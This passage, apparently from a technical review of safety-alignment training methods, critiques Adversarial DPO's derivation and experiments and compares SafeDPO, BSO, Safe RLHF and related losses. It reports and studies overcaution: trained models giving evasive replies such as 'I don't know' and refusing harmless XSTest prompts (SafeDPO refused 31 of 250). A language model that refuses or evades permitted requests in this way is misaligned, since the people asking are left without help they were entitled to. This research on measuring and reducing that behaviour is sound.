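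The optimiser complicates both explanations. Plain gradient descent takes steps proportional to the gradient, so reducing the weight to one seventy-fifth shortens the steps by the same factor. Adam and its variant AdamW, the usual choices for language models, divide each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. If every gradient shrinks by the same factor, this division largely cancels the change. Kruzhilov found that AdamW partly hides the effect of a small β, although training still stalled when β was very small. Kim and Lee do not name their optimiser. If they used Adam, a uniformly low weight would have slowed training much less than it would under plain gradient descent.

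Adam does not even out the differences *between* triples, however. If nine triples in a batch of ten start with R_γ = 5 and one starts with R_γ = 0, that one has 89% of the total weight. Adam then scales up the combined gradient, so a single triple largely determines a step of nearly normal length. That could make training noisier, the opposite of what Kim and Lee report. The outcome depends on how widely R_γ varies across their data, and they give no figures for that.

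The damping cannot have been complete, because training changed the model's behaviour considerably. The damping is still a plausible partial cause of the smoother curve, along with the smaller β.

### Where the derivation fails

The objective uses unsafe responses sampled from π_tox. Since π_tox is frozen, the average penalty on these responses is a constant that changing the policy can't lower. That leaves the added divergence term, KL(π ‖ π_tox). This divergence is an average over responses sampled from π, but the samples here come from π_tox. Over those samples, log π(y_u) − log π_tox(y_u) averages to −KL(π_tox ‖ π), which has the opposite sign and the models in reverse order. It is at most zero, and it equals zero only when the policy and the toxic model are identical. Because the objective adds this term, maximising the objective as written would train the policy to imitate the toxic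 model.

Kim and Lee's account is inconsistent. They describe the objective as maximising the policy's divergence from the toxic model, but when they assess training, they say that lower values of the "toxic KL" are preferable. The second statement matches the loss, which lowers log π(y_u).

The step to an optimal policy has a separate fault. In DPO's derivation, the constant Z(x) makes the optimal policy π* a proper distribution. Rafailov and colleagues can therefore reduce their objective to KL(π ‖ π*) plus a constant, and a result known as Gibbs' inequality guarantees that this divergence is smallest when π equals π*. Kim and Lee use the same argument with a ratio,

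π(y) / π(y_u)^(γ/β)

in place of a probability. They justify this by noting that π* is non-negative and adds up to one. That is true of π*, but the ratio can be greater than one, and it has no fixed sum. Gibbs' inequality therefore does not apply to it.

Kim and Lee's claimed minimum, π = π*, is not a minimum. They minimise KL(π ‖ π*) minus γ/β times the average of log π(y_u) − log π*(y_u) over toxic responses. This expression equals zero when π = π*. If the policy moves a small distance ε from π* towards π_tox, the divergence grows in proportion to ε², while the average log-probability of the toxic responses grows in proportion to ε. For small ε the second change is larger, so the total falls below zero. This holds for any π* that differs from π_tox.

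The Bradley–Terry step has a problem with signs. Kim and Lee compare r(y_c) − p(y_u) with r(y_r) − p(y_c). The difference is

r(y_c) − r(y_r) + p(y_c) − p(y_u)

which is large when the *chosen* response has the higher p. So p behaves like a second reward, although they introduce it as a penalty. In the appendix of the Kim and Lee paper, the γ term also changes sign between two lines, and the final formula there works out as R_β − R_γ. Training with that version would make unsafe responses more likely. The main text has R_β + R_γ and explains that the policy should give the toxic response a lower probability than the toxic model does, so the appendix almost certainly contains a slip.

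For comparison, *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives an exact solution for training with several reference models. The divergence from each reference model has a positive weight, and the weights add up to one. The optimal policy is proportional to the product of the reference models, each raised to the power of its weight, times an exponential of the reward.

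Adversarial DPO falls outside that result because it rewards distance from one of its models, but the same algebra works for a corrected objective as long as β is greater than γ. Suppose that both divergences are genuine and that the penalty applies to the policy's own responses. With β = 0.3 and γ = 0.2, the optimal policy is then

π*(y) = π_ref(y)³ × π_tox(y)⁻² × exp(10 × [r(y) − p(y)]) / Z

Responses that the toxic model favours lose probability, as intended. But when the Bradley–Terry model compares a chosen response with a rejected one under this policy, the gradient pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down, each with strength β − γ = 0.1. The published method has strengths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so a sound derivation from this objective leads to a different loss. If γ were at least β, the optimum would generally put all its probability on a single response, which is the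 collapse that the KL penalty is supposed to prevent.

### The loss as a proposal

None of these faults affects the gradient, which follows from the loss alone. The loss still pushes the chosen response up and the other two down, with the shared weight. Each margin also makes sense separately. R_γ is an ordinary DPO margin with the toxic model as the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, their formula can represent any reward that fits the Bradley–Terry model with any given reference model. Training on R_γ alone would start from the toxic model's preferences and learn a reward that ranks safe responses above unsafe ones.

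DPO's derivation links its loss to an objective, so a developer knows what the policy is supposed to approach and what β trades off. Adversarial DPO has no equivalent derivation for the sum of its two margins, and γ is simply a setting to tune. The case for using it therefore has to come from experiments, as is common for training methods.

The choice of a toxic reference model therefore needs its own test. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) found that DPO with a single reference model beat almost every multiple-reference method it tried. It suggests that a reference model mainly keeps the text grammatical and coherent, while most of what the policy learns comes from the preference data. Those experiments did not include a deliberately toxic reference, so they are only indirect evidence about Adversarial DPO.

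A simple comparison would replace π_tox with π_ref in R_γ. The unsafe responses and the strengths of the three pushes would stay the same, but R_γ would start at zero and every triple would start with a weight of 0.5. If training became less stable, the toxic reference model probably caused the smoother curve. If training stayed as stable, that would support Kim and Lee's explanation that the criterion is clearer.

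## What the Adversarial DPO experiment found

Kim and Lee tested Adversarial DPO on one small model, with GPT-4 as the judge. Both Adversarial DPO and ordinary DPO cut toxicity sharply, and ordinary DPO cut it further. Adversarial DPO produced less evasive responses, and more coherent ones in everyday conversation. It is uncertain how much of this advantage comes from the penalty on unsafe responses, because the two methods also had different settings and, in the main comparison, different starting models.

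### Training and tests

Kim and Lee train the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 through LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the network, while the original weights stay fixed. The data are about 16,000 dialogues, a tenth of Anthropic's collection. They use 40% of these for supervised fine-tuning. For the other 60%, roughly 9,600 dialogues, the model generates the new responses that make up the preference data. They set aside a fifth of the preference data for validation, so they train each method on at most about 7,700 prompts.

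The 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 labelled the responses. Its instructions were to pick the best one "considering coherent, helpful, not toxic, and not evasive", and to prefer the more concise of two equally good ones. So the labels were already meant to penalise evasive replies.

Ordinary DPO starts from a model fine-tuned without toxic dialogues, while adversarial DPO starts from the model that learned to write toxic replies after the control token. Because the second model has seen extra data, Kim and Lee also run ordinary DPO from it to make the comparison fairer.

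The adversarial test has 772 entries from the test portion of Bot Adversarial Dialogue. The model writes the next reply in each conversation at a temperature of 1.2. The other test uses Blended Skill Talk, a collection of everyday conversations in which people show knowledge, empathy or an assigned personality. GPT-4 judges separately whether each reply is coherent, evasive or toxic. A reply is coherent if it fits the conversation so far, evasive if it avoids a direct answer, for instance with "I don't know", and toxic if it is violent, biased or aggressive, or could lead to harm.

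| Training | Adversarial: toxic | Adversarial: evasive | Adversarial: coherent | Everyday: toxic | Everyday: evasive | Everyday: coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on Anthropic's original responses | 3.2% | 47.5% | 80.6% | – | – | – |
| Fine-tuning without toxic dialogues | 4.7% | 35.1% | 86.0% | 0.2% | 9.4% | 91.3% |
| Fine-tuning with toxic dialogues | 13.3% | 31.7% | 73.8% | 0.1% | 2.2% | 98.5% |
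| DPO, started without toxic dialogues | 0.1% | 56.0% | 91.5% | 0.0% | 23.7% | 81.5% |
| DPO, started with toxic dialogues | 0.2% | 41.5% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 10.9% | 87.7% |
| Adversarial DPO, started with toxic dialogues | 1.2% | 33.9% | 92.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 98.0% |

### Toxicity

Kim and Lee write that Adversarial DPO brought every toxicity figure below 1%, but their table lists 1.2% on the adversarial test. That is about nine toxic replies out of 772, compared with one or two for each DPO model. The difference is uncertain because the counts are so small. If the methods were equally toxic and all replies were independent, a split at least as uneven as nine to two would occur about 7% of the time.

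Still, none of these results suggest that the penalty suppresses toxicity more strongly than ordinary DPO does. Ordinary DPO, whose loss has no term for unsafe responses, reduced the toxic-token model's toxicity from 13.3% to 0.2%. The results on everyday conversation don't show which method suppresses toxicity more, because every model was almost never toxic there.

Some of DPO's lower toxicity could come from evasion, since "I don't know" is rarely toxic. But if all the toxic replies were direct ones, about 1.8% of the direct replies from Adversarial DPO were toxic, compared with 0.3% for DPO from the same starting model. Evasion would explain this remaining gap only if the DPO model evaded mainly on the prompts most likely to lead to a toxic reply, which is possible.

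The adversarial test is also narrow because its recorded messages don't adapt to the model under test. Low toxicity on them is weak evidence that the trained model would resist attacks designed for it.

### Evasiveness and coherence

Kim and Lee illustrate the difference between DPO and Adversarial DPO with a user who has lost a job and wants help burning down the boss's house. The reference model gives a decent answer, declining to help with the fire and offering to help find a new job. DPO makes the reply worse in this example, as the model asks the user to hold on and explain the question. The Adversarial DPO model replies that this doesn't sound reasonable, sympathises about the job and suggests talking to a friend or relative.

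On average, DPO raised the share of evasive replies on the adversarial test from 31.7% to 41.5%, while Adversarial DPO, starting from the same model, raised it only to 33.9%. Adversarial DPO therefore added little evasiveness but did not remove what was already there.

For every 772 adversarial dialogues, Adversarial DPO produced about 59 fewer evasive replies and seven or eight more toxic ones than DPO from the same starting model. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how bad the toxic replies were, which a yes-or-no label doesn't show.

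The clearest result comes from everyday conversation, where Adversarial DPO raised its starting model's evasiveness by half a point and lowered its coherence by half a point. DPO from the same model raised evasiveness by 8.7 points and lowered coherence by 10.8. DPO's two changes may partly be the same failure counted twice, because "I don't understand" in the middle of small talk is both evasive and out of place. On the adversarial test, the three preference-trained models differed by less than three points in coherence.

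### How much comes from the starting model

Adversarial DPO is 22.1 points less evasive than the headline DPO model on the adversarial test. Starting ordinary DPO from the toxic-token model accounts for 14.5 of those points, which leaves 7.6, about a third, for the new loss and its settings. In everyday conversation, the change of starting model accounts for 12.8 points of the 21.0-point reduction in evasiveness, but only 6.2 points of the 16.5-point gain in coherence.

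Kim and Lee suggest that unsafe dialogues give the model extra contextual information. A simpler possibility is that the model learned to chat from Bot Adversarial Dialogue, which consists of conversations with chatbots, whereas Anthropic's data consist of exchanges with an assistant. Before any preference training, the toxic-token model was evasive in 2.2% of everyday replies, compared with 9.4% for the other fine-tuned model. Training on harmless small talk might have had the same effect, but the experiment did not test this. The toxic dialogues also come from the same collection as the adversarial test, which could help any model trained on them do better on that test.

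### Differences in settings

The fairer comparison still varies β (0.9 for DPO and 0.3 for Adversarial DPO) and the number of passes through the data (two and four) as well as the loss. Kim and Lee trained models with both methods for five passes and report only the ones they considered best. They don't explain how they weighed toxicity against evasiveness, and a different weighting could have selected a less evasive and slightly more toxic DPO model.

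Adversarial DPO may merely be a gentler form of DPO training. As the previous section explained, its loss can give each prompt a very low weight. Starting from the same model, Adversarial DPO achieved 92% of DPO's reduction in toxicity with 22% of its increase in evasiveness. If toxicity falls early in DPO training and evasiveness rises later, stopping DPO sooner could give much the same result. The paper doesn't include the figures for intermediate checkpoints that would show whether it does.

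A further DPO run with β = 0.3 and four passes would show how much the settings matter. Another, with the toxic replies added as ordinary rejected responses, would separate the effect of the unsafe data from that of the new loss. Without that second run, it is unclear whether Adversarial DPO's combined formula does anything that extra pairs would not.

Kim and Lee conclude that Adversarial DPO is more stable across a range of hyperparameters, but their table covers one setting per method, with a single random seed. A second seed might have widened or narrowed the 7.6-point gap.

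The test prompts also add some uncertainty. According to *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, the test portion of Bot Adversarial Dialogue contains 191 conversations, so the 772 prompts probably include about four from each conversation. If all 772 replies are independent, the 7.6-point gap is about three standard errors and would be hard to attribute to chance. If replies within a conversation are so similar that the effective sample size is 191, the gap is about one and a half standard errors.

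No one appears to have independently replicated Adversarial DPO or included it in a later comparison. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* describes it in two sentences and adds no results. A later method for models that process images is also abbreviated ADPO, but it adds adversarial training to DPO, so its results are not evidence about Kim and Lee's loss.

### The reliability of the judge

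To check GPT-4's judgements, Kim and Lee had three graduate students judge 300 of the replies. They report agreement as an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of GPT-4's "yes" answers that the students agreed with and the share of the students' "yes" answers that GPT-4 matched. The score was 0.843 for coherence, 0.781 for toxicity and 0.704 for evasiveness, an average of 0.776.

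The students and GPT-4 agreed least on evasiveness, where Adversarial DPO has its main advantage. For comparison, if 40% of replies are evasive, a judge that labelled every reply evasive would have an F1 score of 0.57 on the "yes" answers. Kim and Lee explain the low agreement by noting that some evasive replies can seem appropriate. The instructions also differed slightly. The students were told to count asking the user to rephrase as evasive, while GPT-4's prompt put more weight on whether the reply was direct and confident.

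Random mistakes by the judge would tend to make the methods look more alike, so they are unlikely to have produced the gap, but a consistent bias could have. If GPT-4 counted a brief refusal as evasive but a scolding as direct, a model that scolded more would get a better score without being any more helpful. Separate agreement figures for each model would help rule this out, but the paper gives only overall figures.

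### Why DPO might make a model evasive

Kim and Lee blame vague criteria, which they think favour bland replies that do moderately well on most pairs. They expect the problem to be worse when preference data cover many values, because the reason one response beat another then varies from pair to pair. The unsafe responses are meant to supply the missing criterion.

The labelling instructions give this some support, since they combine four qualities, and then brevity, in a single label. But the argument has two weak points. First, DPO doesn't reward the policy for a dull reply it generates during training, because the loss depends only on the responses in the data. A dull reply becomes more likely if it resembles the chosen responses, or if it gains probability that other responses lose, which a later section examines. Second, an evasive reply is usually safe, so a penalty on unsafe responses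 doesn't directly discourage evasion and might even encourage it.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues instead attributed evasiveness to labels from crowdworkers whose instructions did not discourage it. They trained a new model with harmlessness labels from an AI system that followed written principles, without a separate penalty on unsafe responses, and found it "virtually never evasive". Training also included a stage in which the model criticised and revised its own answers, so the labels may not fully explain the result, but the result shows that an explicit penalty isn't the only way to avoid evasiveness.

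Kim and Lee's labelling model was told to avoid evasive responses, so bad instructions alone can't explain their result. The model may not have followed its instructions well, since it is a chat model with its own safety training and could favour cautious replies. In the crystal meth example from the previous section, the chosen response is a two-sentence refusal on the grounds that making the drug is illegal. The rejected one offers to help but asks the user to explain, which is evasive by the students' guidelines. One pair can't settle the question, but counting evasive replies among all the chosen and rejected responses would be an easy way to test the explanation. If they were more common among the chosen ones, DPO would have been training the model to prefer evasive replies.

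The first row of the table suggests that imitation also contributes to evasiveness. Before any preference training, the model fine-tuned on Anthropic's original responses was evasive 47.5% of the time on the adversarial test, more often than the model produced by applying DPO to the toxic-token model.

### Evasiveness is not a measure of diversity

Kim and Lee also credit Adversarial DPO with keeping responses diverse, but they infer this from its low evasiveness rather than measuring it. They compare DPO's evasiveness to mode collapse, in which a model gives much the same output again and again. If the DPO model often falls back on "I don't know", its replies probably are less varied.

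The inference can fail in either direction. *Constitutional AI* reports that models which answered harmful prompts directly could still become repetitive after too much training, adding stock reassurance to most of these replies, such as telling users that they were valued and cared for. GPT-4 could fairly label such replies as not evasive.

Evasive replies can also vary. One of the chatbots in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* responds to unsafe messages by changing the subject to a topic picked at random from 1,087, such as Cheetos or Piccadilly Circus. It would score as highly diverse on a test that only counted different topics, although it never answers the user.

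## Safety labels and margins on preference pairs

Adversarial DPO needs a third, unsafe response for every prompt. Developers can also make safety a separate criterion with only two responses per prompt, if each response is labelled safe or unsafe. The labels then determine which response the model should learn to prefer and how far training should push the two apart. This approach also requires a judgement of which response is more helpful, and the PKU-SafeRLHF data already contain both the judgements and the labels.

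### A limit on average harm

This line of work began with reinforcement learning. *Safe RLHF* (2023) uses two scoring models, a reward model r for helpfulness and a cost model c for harm, which learn from separate human judgements. The aim is the highest average reward that keeps the average cost below a limit d. Besides the usual KL penalty, the objective is

average of r − λ × (c − d)

where λ acts as a price on harm. The algorithm updates the policy and λ in turn, raising λ while the average cost is above the limit and lowering it once the cost is below.

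Limiting the average cost can still allow unsafe responses. Safe responses have costs of zero or less, so if d is 0, nine responses with a cost of −1 can offset one with a cost of 9. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) also states that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit.

A version from the following year, *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), replaces reinforcement learning with DPO. It scores both responses by r − λ × c, uses the higher-scoring one as the chosen response, and repeats the training as λ changes. It still needs the models that produce r and c.

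### Swapping and dropping pairs

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, a paper from LG AI Research, start from a stricter rule, that the policy should give unsafe responses no probability at all. They express this by setting the reward of every unsafe response to minus infinity. DPO's formula for the optimal policy then becomes

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x) if y is safe, and 0 if y is unsafe

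For this to work, the reference model must give safe responses some minimum probability on every prompt. Kim and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, since a refusal is always possible.

The infinite penalty also determines how to treat each pair. In the Bradley–Terry model, a response with a finite reward beats one with a reward of minus infinity every time, so the safe response must be the chosen one whatever the annotators thought of its helpfulness. SafeDPO therefore needs no scoring models, only an edit to the data:

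| More helpful response | Less helpful response | Treatment | Extra margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Keep the order | None |
| Safe | Unsafe | Keep the order | Δ |
| Unsafe | Safe | Swap the two | Δ |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Drop the pair | – |

In the example of the neighbour's barking dog, the useful answer is preferred to "I'm not sure I can help with that", and both are safe. SafeDPO keeps this pair, which Kumar and colleagues' filter would remove. When the useful answer is preferred to the one recommending a sleeping tablet, SafeDPO keeps the order and uses a larger margin.

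If annotators find a response recommending a sleeping tablet more helpful than "I'm not sure I can help with that", SafeDPO swaps the pair. This stops training from favouring the tablet, but it pushes the model towards the evasive answer, the only safe response in the pair. If both responses are unsafe, such as when one recommends a sleeping tablet and the other rat poison, SafeDPO drops the pair.

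Each pair has its own loss, so a large margin on one pair doesn't directly weaken the training signal from another. In Adversarial DPO, however, a prompt's two comparisons share one weight, so a large margin on one directly weakens the training signal from the other.

### How the extra margin changes training

On a mixed pair, with one safe and one unsafe response, the SafeDPO loss is

loss = −log σ(β × margin − Δ)

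and the weight on the pair is σ(Δ − β × margin). With β = 0.1, the value that Kim and colleagues use, the weight changes as follows:

| Margin | Δ = 0 | Δ = 5 | Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.993 | 0.99995 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.5 | 0.993 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.007 | 0.5 |

At the start of training the margin is 0, and Δ = 5 raises the weight from 0.5 to about 0.99. A larger Δ adds little at the first step, since the weight can't exceed 1. Δ has a larger effect later in training. At a margin of 50, ordinary DPO gives a pair almost no weight, whereas with Δ = 10 the pair still has nearly its full weight.

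Adversarial DPO's toxic reference model can make the loss on a triple low before training begins, as if the model had almost learned it, whereas SafeDPO's loss on every mixed pair stays high until the margin is large.

If Δ is very large, the weight stays close to 1 throughout training, and the loss behaves much like the unweighted version that Rafailov and colleagues found could make a model degenerate. Kim and colleagues found that helpfulness declined at Δ = 50 and recommend values up to about 10.

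A large margin also doesn't guarantee a change in behaviour. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian Portuguese model, describes a DPO run in which the model ranked nearly all the training pairs correctly but its freely generated answers didn't change. The margin compares two fixed texts, and the answer the model generates for a user may begin quite differently from either.

### What SafeDPO achieved

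Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on about 27,000 pairs from an early release of the PKU-SafeRLHF data, with Δ = 10. They compared it with Safe RLHF and with DPO trained on different labels. One comparison method removes every pair whose preferred response is unsafe.

The helpfulness scores below come from a reward model, on a scale where the fine-tuned starting model scores 0 and the model trained with DPO on helpfulness labels scores 10. A cost model and GPT-4 each judged safety. The last column covers XSTest, whose prompts include 250 harmless ones, many of which sound dangerous, such as a question about killing someone in a video game.

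| Training | Helpfulness | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4) | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0 | 45.5% | 53.0% | – |
| DPO, helpfulness labels | 10 | 37.6% | 43.4% | 0% |
| DPO, harmlessness labels | 0.5 | 75.7% | 83.8% | 4.0% |
| DPO, unsafe preferred responses removed | 9.1 | 49.8% | 58.7% | 0.4% |
| Safe RLHF | 4.2 | 89.0% | 96.6% | 3.2% |
| SafeDPO | 4.6 | 96.9% | 100% | 12.4% |

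SafeDPO was the safest of the methods compared, and it trained in 23 minutes. Safe RLHF and its two scoring models took nearly ten hours to train. Safe RLHF has to generate new responses throughout training and keep six networks in memory, while SafeDPO needs only the policy and the reference model.

Most of the gain in safety seems to come from the swapped pairs. When Kim and colleagues added Δ = 10 to the method that removes unsafe preferred responses, 62.1% of the resulting model's responses were safe, compared with 97.2% for SafeDPO in the same tests. The two training sets differ only in the swapped pairs, which also account for a fall in helpfulness from 8.8 to 4.9. This makes sense, because swapped pairs come from the prompts where helpfulness and safety conflict most directly.

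Kim and colleagues describe the benefit of adding the extra margin, Δ, to forms of DPO other than SafeDPO as modest, but with harmlessness labels it raised the share of safe responses from 76.8% to 93.9% and helpfulness from 1.0 to 3.4. SafeDPO depends less on the margin, and even at Δ = 0 its share of safe responses was comparable to Safe RLHF's.

SafeDPO's helpfulness rating depends on whether complying with a harmful request counts as helpful. Five human annotators who were told to count it as helpful rated 86.8% of the fine-tuned model's responses helpful, but only 49.9% of SafeDPO's. GPT-4 instead gave SafeDPO the higher average helpfulness score, 8.14 out of 10 compared with 4.25 for the fine-tuned model. To reduce this effect, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare only pairs of answers that were both safe. It judged SafeDPO's answer more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 59.7% of comparisons.

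The clearest drawback is over-refusal. SafeDPO refused 31 of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts, at least in part, and Safe RLHF refused 8. On the 200 harmful prompts in the same test, all of SafeDPO's responses were safe, compared with 84.5% of Safe RLHF's. Kim and colleagues attribute the refusals to the strict rule that unsafe responses should have no probability. But a normal answer to a question about a video game is safe, so that rule would not make the optimal policy refuse it. More likely, the model generalises too broadly from swapped pairs in which a cautious reply is preferred to a direct one. Adding pairs in which a needless refusal is the rejected response, as NVIDIA did for its reward model, might help.

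### A finite penalty

Nguyen and colleagues use a finite penalty in place of the infinite one. In their method, Bregman Safety Optimization (BSO), the reward is

r(x,y) − C × s(x,y)

where s is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. For any two responses a and b, the optimal policy must then satisfy

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] × exp([r(a) − r(b)] / β) × exp(−C × [s(a) − s(b)] / β)

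The factors represent the reference model's preference, the difference in helpfulness and the correction for safety. Suppose people find the sleeping-tablet answer more helpful than "I'm not sure I can help with that" 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. With β = 0.1 and no penalty (C = 0), the optimal policy gives the tablet answer a margin of 10 over the evasive one. At C = 1 the penalty cancels the difference in helpfulness, and at C = 5 the evasive answer has a margin of 40.

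BSO trains the policy to match this ratio. It measures the mismatch with a Bregman divergence, a distance-like measure defined by a convex function, so each choice of function gives a different loss. The convex function that corresponds to the logistic function gives a loss of the same form as SafeDPO's, with C in place of Δ.

Nguyen and colleagues say this explains a term that SafeDPO had introduced as a heuristic. In their analysis, the constant Δ affects the optimal policy, whereas Kim and colleagues prove that it has no effect. The two results are compatible because they apply to different data.

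In the original data, people sometimes choose the safe response and sometimes the unsafe one. Training balances these choices and settles where β × margin equals the difference in helpfulness plus C. After the swap, the safe response is always the chosen one, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and the optimum gives the unsafe response zero probability whatever the value of Δ. A real network never reaches this optimum because it gives every response some probability, so Δ can still affect where training ends up.

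Kim and colleagues' proof shows that Δ does no harm at the optimum, but it doesn't explain why the loss should include Δ or how large it should be. Nguyen and colleagues give a reason, but it applies only to unswapped data, and their practical algorithm also swaps and drops pairs. They use the swap to imitate a very large C but also keep a moderate C in the loss, so the penalty applies twice and their derivation no longer determines its size. In practice, the constant in both methods can fairly be called a heuristic.

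### How large the penalty should be

Nguyen and colleagues tested values of C from 5 to 50 on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. Low values made the model only slightly safer. C = 30 gave the best balance of safety and helpfulness, and its responses were slightly safer than SafeDPO's. At 40 and above, responses became less helpful and less safe.

The theory doesn't predict that decline. In the formula for the optimal policy, a larger C always makes unsafe responses less likely relative to safe ones. Kim and colleagues derive the finite penalty needed to keep the total probability of unsafe responses below a chosen level. If rewards span a range of 10, β is 0.1 and the reference model gives safe responses at least a 1% chance, a penalty of about 11.2 keeps that total below 0.1%. A higher penalty would change the optimum very little, so the decline must come from training, as it probably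 did for SafeDPO at Δ = 50.

BSO's preferred loss makes such trouble more likely. Its weight on a mixed pair is

(R^(1+λ) + R^(−λ)) / 4, with R = exp(C − β × margin)

where λ is now a setting that controls how strongly the loss emphasises these pairs. At the best settings, C = 30 and λ = 0.2, the formula gives a starting weight of about 10¹⁵. A pair of two safe responses starts at 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues cap the size of the gradient and use an optimiser that rescales it, which keeps the steps from exploding. But a single mixed pair should still dominate any batch that contains it until its margin becomes large.

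The R^(−λ) term also causes a problem because it grows once a pair is well separated. DPO's weight on a pair shrinks as the policy learns it, but with this term the weight eventually rises again. On swapped pairs, the loss can fall without limit. This may help explain why safety and helpfulness both collapsed when Nguyen and colleagues raised λ to 0.6 or higher.

With the moderate settings, BSO did better than SafeDPO and Safe RLHF on safety and helpfulness together on both the Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, though its lead was smaller on Llama. Nguyen and colleagues searched for good settings only on the Qwen model, and they acknowledge that the best values may differ between models and data sets.

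### A margin for each category of harm

A single value of Δ applies the same pressure to every kind of harm, and a low overall rate of unsafe responses can hide a high rate on one subject. The cost model classified 25 of 798 SafeDPO responses as unsafe. If all 25 had been about a subject that made up 5% of the prompts, more than 60% of the responses on that subject would have been unsafe.

*Cat-DPO* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) gives each category of harm its own margin. The margin grows while the model still produces unsafe responses in that category and shrinks once the model has improved. Safe RLHF adjusts λ in a similar way, but Cat-DPO uses a separate limit for each category and works within a DPO loss. Yang and colleagues compared Cat-DPO with six other preference-learning methods on two base models. They report better overall helpfulness and harmlessness and a smaller gap between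 the best and worst categories.

An adaptive margin can also be smaller for categories of harm that the model already avoids, which might reduce over-refusal. A fixed Δ applies the same margin to every category. However, an adaptive margin requires a category label for every training example, and a wrong or overly broad label would increase the margin for the wrong examples.

### Separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts

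SafeDPO labels responses as safe or unsafe without considering whether the prompt was harmful. A needless refusal therefore counts as safe, and it is the rejected response only if the data pair it with a better safe answer. Reinforcement learning can score the same refusal differently depending on the prompt.

In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a reward model to score responses from models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It scores each response for safety, usefulness and honesty. On a harmful prompt, the reward is the safety score alone. On a harmless prompt, it is the lower of the safety score and the average of all three scores.

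A refusal might score 1.0 for safety, 0.1 for usefulness and 0.7 for honesty, while a full answer scores 0.9 on each. On a harmless prompt, the refusal's overall score is 0.6 and the full answer's is 0.9. If only safety counted, the refusal would score higher, at 1.0 to 0.9.

Chen and colleagues also apply the KL penalty only on harmless prompts, so it doesn't limit changes in how the model handles harmful ones. On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, over-refusal on XSTest was 14.4% with neither this measure nor the special reward for harmless prompts, 7.8% with this measure alone, and 1.2% with both. These figures aren't directly comparable with SafeDPO's, since the base models and judges differ, but they suggest that a model can become much safer without refusing many more harmless requests.

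### What the dropped pairs contained

Kim et al. and Nguyen et al. both drop pairs with two unsafe responses, for much the same reason. The optimal policy gives both responses almost no probability, so their ranking hardly matters. But the policy is far from optimal when training starts. Before SafeDPO training, the cost model classified 54.5% of the fine-tuned model's responses as unsafe.

SafeDPO would drop about 12,700 of its 27,000 training pairs if the full PKU-SafeRLHF collection's rate of 47% applied to them.

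Pairs in which both responses are unsafe are most common on the prompts that models handle worst. If a model gives a safe response to a prompt only 5% of the time, two independent samples will both be unsafe about 90% of the time. If it gives a safe response 95% of the time, both will be unsafe only 0.25% of the time. Dropping these pairs can therefore remove a difficult prompt from training, even though the data contain two examples of what the model shouldn't write.

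Chen and colleagues encountered the same problem in reinforcement learning. They start from GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If all the responses are equally unsafe, none is above or below average, and the model learns nothing from the comparison. When each response has a 5% chance of being safe, a group of eight will be entirely unsafe about two thirds of the time.

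One proposed remedy is to raise the probability of a safe reference answer to each harmful prompt. Adding these answers to GRPO with a filter that keeps the most informative responses increased the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 24.3% to 49.7%. But when training also used the separate rewards and the restricted KL penalty, removing the reference answers lowered the share only from 50.6% to 50.4%.

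SafeDPO could use a similar remedy. Adding one safe answer to a dropped prompt would make two mixed pairs, one with each unsafe response. But if a different model generated the safe answer, the policy might learn only to distinguish between the models' outputs.

Dropping pairs in which both responses are unsafe also discards information about severity. An answer that suggests rat poison is worse than one that suggests a sleeping tablet, but SafeDPO gives both a reward of minus infinity. A model that still makes mistakes after training would do less damage if it had learned the difference. Keeping the pair in an ordinary DPO loss is also risky, because the sleeping tablet answer would become the chosen response and training would raise its probability.

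Neither paper isolates the effect of dropping these pairs. The closest comparison is between SafeDPO, which drops them, and DPO on harmlessness labels with Δ = 10, which keeps them. SafeDPO produced 97.2% safe responses and DPO produced 93.9%, with a slightly worse average cost score. This gives no sign that keeping the pairs helps, but the two methods also rank pairs of safe responses by different criteria, which could explain the gap.

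When both responses in a pair are unsafe, a DPO-style loss can lower the probability of one relative to the other, but it cannot require both to become less likely. A loss that does so has to penalise each unsafe response separately.

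## Penalising unsafe responses in a separate loss term

The simplest such loss is the log-probability of the unsafe response itself:

loss = log π(y_u|x)

Training lowers the probability of the unsafe response as far as it can. This is called gradient ascent because each step increases the loss that ordinary fine-tuning would reduce. It needs neither a chosen response nor a ranking, so it can use the prompts that SafeDPO drops, but it tends to ruin the model.

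### Why gradient ascent ruins a model

Ordinary fine-tuning makes a token with probability p more likely by raising its raw score with strength 1 − p. This push weakens as the model learns the token, falling to 0.01 at p = 0.99. Gradient ascent lowers the score of an unsafe token with the same strength, so the push is weak while the token is likely and close to full strength when the token is already very unlikely, reaching 0.99 at p = 0.01.

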